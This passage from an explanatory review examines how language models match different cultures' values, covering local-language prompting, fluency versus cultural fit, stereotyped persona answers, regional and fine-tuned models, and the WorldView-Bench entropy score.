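The studies gave the models different tasks. Liu and colleagues asked how "humans may respond", so a model reading the question in Chinese could reasonably take "humans" to mean people in China. The language-only prompts in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* asked for the answer closest to the model's own view. They gave the model no reason to consider the opinions of the language's speakers, and three of the four models did slightly worse than in English.

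The measures also differ. Liu and colleagues compared a model with one country at a time, whereas a correlation across countries compares the model's answers in 11 languages. If the model uses the rating scale differently from one language to another, as may have happened with the estimates of everyday norms, the correlation falls even if each answer has moved closer to the right country's answer. Using English for every prompt avoids this problem.

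Bulté and Rigouts Terryn also measured how closely the models' answers to all 23 questions correlated with those of each country's respondents. This measure avoids comparing one language with another. The correlations below are for prompts that asked for the country's perspective.

| Country | Prompt in the local language | Prompt in English |
|---|---|---|
| China | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| India | 0.33 | 0.20 |
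| Japan | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Brazil | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Iran | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Egypt | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Germany | 0.80 | 0.85 |

Here the local language did better in four of the seven countries. Liu and colleagues also included China, Japan and Brazil among the ten countries they tested, so the results of the two studies differ less than their conclusions suggest. Some of the differences in the table are small enough to be noise.

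The choice of models may also matter. Liu and colleagues included GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, which are newer than most of the models in the other study. They also found that changing the language worked better in larger versions of Qwen2.5.

Prompting in the local language may help partly because survey questions differ in meaning between translations, not because the language brings out knowledge of the culture. The German version of the World Values Survey asks about sex with frequently changing partners where the English version asks about "casual sex". A model that reads the German version is judging the same behaviour as the German respondents did, so its answer may match theirs better.

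The models' default persisted when the prompt used a country's language or named the country. When the prompt asked in Chinese for a Chinese person's perspective, the answers correlated at 0.53 with Chinese respondents' answers, but at 0.76 with Germans' and 0.82 with Japanese respondents'. On homosexuality, the models' answers varied between countries about half as much as people's did, even with the most effective prompt.

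### Fluency and cultural fit

In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) tested whether models that are better at a language also match its speakers' values better. They had models imagine surveying ten random people on a topic, in English, Danish, Dutch or Portuguese. They then used GPT-3.5-turbo to label each imagined reply as for or against, and correlated the share in favour with real survey results across topics.

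In Google's Gemma family, models with better language skills matched the surveys better in all four languages. In OpenAI's models, this was true only in English, and in Dutch the more skilled models did worse. The published version adds the OLMo family, where the results were also inconsistent. These results are good evidence that fluency doesn't guarantee cultural fit. They are weak evidence about any one language, because each trend for Gemma and OpenAI is based on only three models.

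The best matches with the surveys were only around 0.4. A model's consistency in answering the same question predicted its match better than its language skills did, so some of the shortfall may be noise rather than a foreign set of values.

The language of the question also affected which country's values the answers resembled. Five of the six models matched Americans better than Dutch people when asked in Dutch, and three matched Americans better than Danes when asked in Danish. None matched Americans better when asked in Portuguese. A test in one European language therefore doesn't show how models will answer in another.

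*MSQA* (2026) tested 21 models on 1,064 factual questions in 11 language groups, taken from local sources rather than translated from English. Models that did well in many languages could still do badly on local culture. Retrieving documents gave only limited and uneven help with obscure facts.

### Stereotypes and state influence

A prompt that names a country can produce a caricature of it. When Bulté and Rigouts Terryn asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to think of an ideal job as a Dutch person, its answer was to organise bicycle tours past windmills, cheese factories and tulip fields. Llama 3.1 70B, answering as a Russian, several times began with "Comrade". A survey score wouldn't detect this, since the numerical answer may still be accurate.

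Prompting in a local language has another drawback, because text in a language also reflects what governments allow people to publish in it. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn cite work by Buyl and colleagues (2024) in which models were more favourable towards political figures who support Chinese values when prompted in Chinese. Censorship or propaganda could have caused this difference, but so could ordinary differences of opinion. Whatever the cause, someone in Taiwan or Singapore who asks in Chinese may get the same slant as someone in Beijing.

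Surveys don't fully solve this problem, because people may be careful about what they tell an interviewer. GPT-5.4 didn't reproduce the high trust in institutions reported in China, and the test counts this as an error. But if some respondents were afraid to criticise the government, a model that matched the survey would be presenting their cautious answers as their real opinions. It's impossible to tell from the survey figures alone how often respondents held back.

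Matching local values can also conflict with other aims. Eren and colleagues cite a study by Zhou and colleagues, which found that models less aligned with WEIRD populations gave answers that varied more between cultures but were also more likely to conflict with human-rights principles. Training a model only to agree with local surveys might have both effects.

Asking a model to estimate local opinion avoids some of these problems. This gave the closest match to the surveys for three of the four newer models, and the answer describes what people in Jordan think rather than giving the model's advice. The estimate can still be a stereotype, but a user can check it against a survey.

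### Retraining the model

A developer can instead build local knowledge into the model. So far, models built for one language or region haven't done better than the large general ones. The 101-question test compared three such models with the general models on estimating local people's answers. Jais, an Arabic model, moved away from the surveys by 0.022 on average in three Arab countries, while GPT-5.4 moved closer by 0.114. Airavata, a Hindi model, moved closer by 0.031 for India, about the same as Claude but a third of GPT-5.4's gain. The comparison shows that a model's regional label is a poor reason to expect local accuracy, but it doesn't show that regional training is useless, because these models are small.

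The content of the training examples may matter more than their language. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) cites an experiment by Jinnai on Japanese moral norms. A model trained on English text that reflected those norms did better than one trained on Japanese text that reflected Western norms.

Czolgowski and Iyasele tried to correct specific errors with a small amount of extra training. They divided survey respondents from the United States, China and Slovakia into 63 groups by country, sex, age and education. Three models answered as members of each group, and the researchers compared the models' answers with those of the respondents in that group. All the results are for one question, "How important is God in your life?", answered on a scale from 1 to 10.

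The researchers gave extra training to two of the three models, the 11-billion-parameter Polish model Bielik and the Chinese model Qwen3-4B. They picked the five groups on which each model did worst and trained it on those groups' answers to other survey questions. Before this training, Bielik answered 5 about 90% of the time when playing an American man aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education. In the survey, 37% of these men chose 10. The training reduced Bielik's error by 16.8%, and its answers improved for all five groups, the clearest improvement the researchers report.

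Before the training, the groups Bielik did worst on were American. Afterwards they were all older Chinese people, and Czolgowski and Iyasele conclude that the training moved the bias rather than removing it. Training on Americans may have made the model's answers more religious in general. That would make its answers for Chinese people worse, because they average 2.8 on this question and Americans average 6.7.

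A change in which groups have the highest error doesn't by itself prove that bias has moved. Suppose the errors are 0.40 for one group and 0.35 for another, and training cuts the first to 0.30. The second group now has the highest error, although its error hasn't changed. A study needs to compare each group's error before and after training, preferably on more than one question.

Separate add-ons for different groups could prevent one correction from spoiling another. Czolgowski and Iyasele describe *OpinionGPT*, which has 11 add-ons and lets the user choose whose perspective to get. This avoids a single compromise between all groups, but the user still has to pick a group, and *SafeWorld*'s results suggest that models need specific training to identify when a norm is relevant.

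### Combining several perspectives

In *WorldView-Bench*, Mushtaq, Taj and colleagues (2026) changed the system around the model instead of retraining it. They asked GPT-4o and other models 175 open-ended questions on culturally significant subjects, and used a program to classify the cultural perspectives in each response. Their main score, normalised entropy, measures how evenly a response covers the perspectives.

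GPT-4o scored 13% without special instructions and 26% with a system prompt telling it to include different worldviews. The score rose to 94% when several copies of the model each played the role of a different culture and the system combined their contributions.

With four possible perspectives, the scores would work like this:

| Share of the response given to each perspective | Entropy score |
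|---|---|
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 12% |
| 40%, 25%, 20%, 15% | 95% |
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 100% |

The score depends only on the shares, not on what the response says about each culture. If a response about funerals swapped the customs of Japan and Nigeria, its score would stay the same. *WorldView-Bench* has no answer key, so it can't detect such a mistake or distinguish a view that most people in a country hold from one that the model has invented.

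The system was also likely to score high because a program that assigns one role to each culture and combines the results will usually mention all those cultures. The rise from 13% to 94% shows that the design produces variety, which is useful to someone who wants an overview of how different societies see a question. But someone in Nairobi who asks what to bring to a funeral there needs one correct answer, and a response that gave only that answer would score close to zero.
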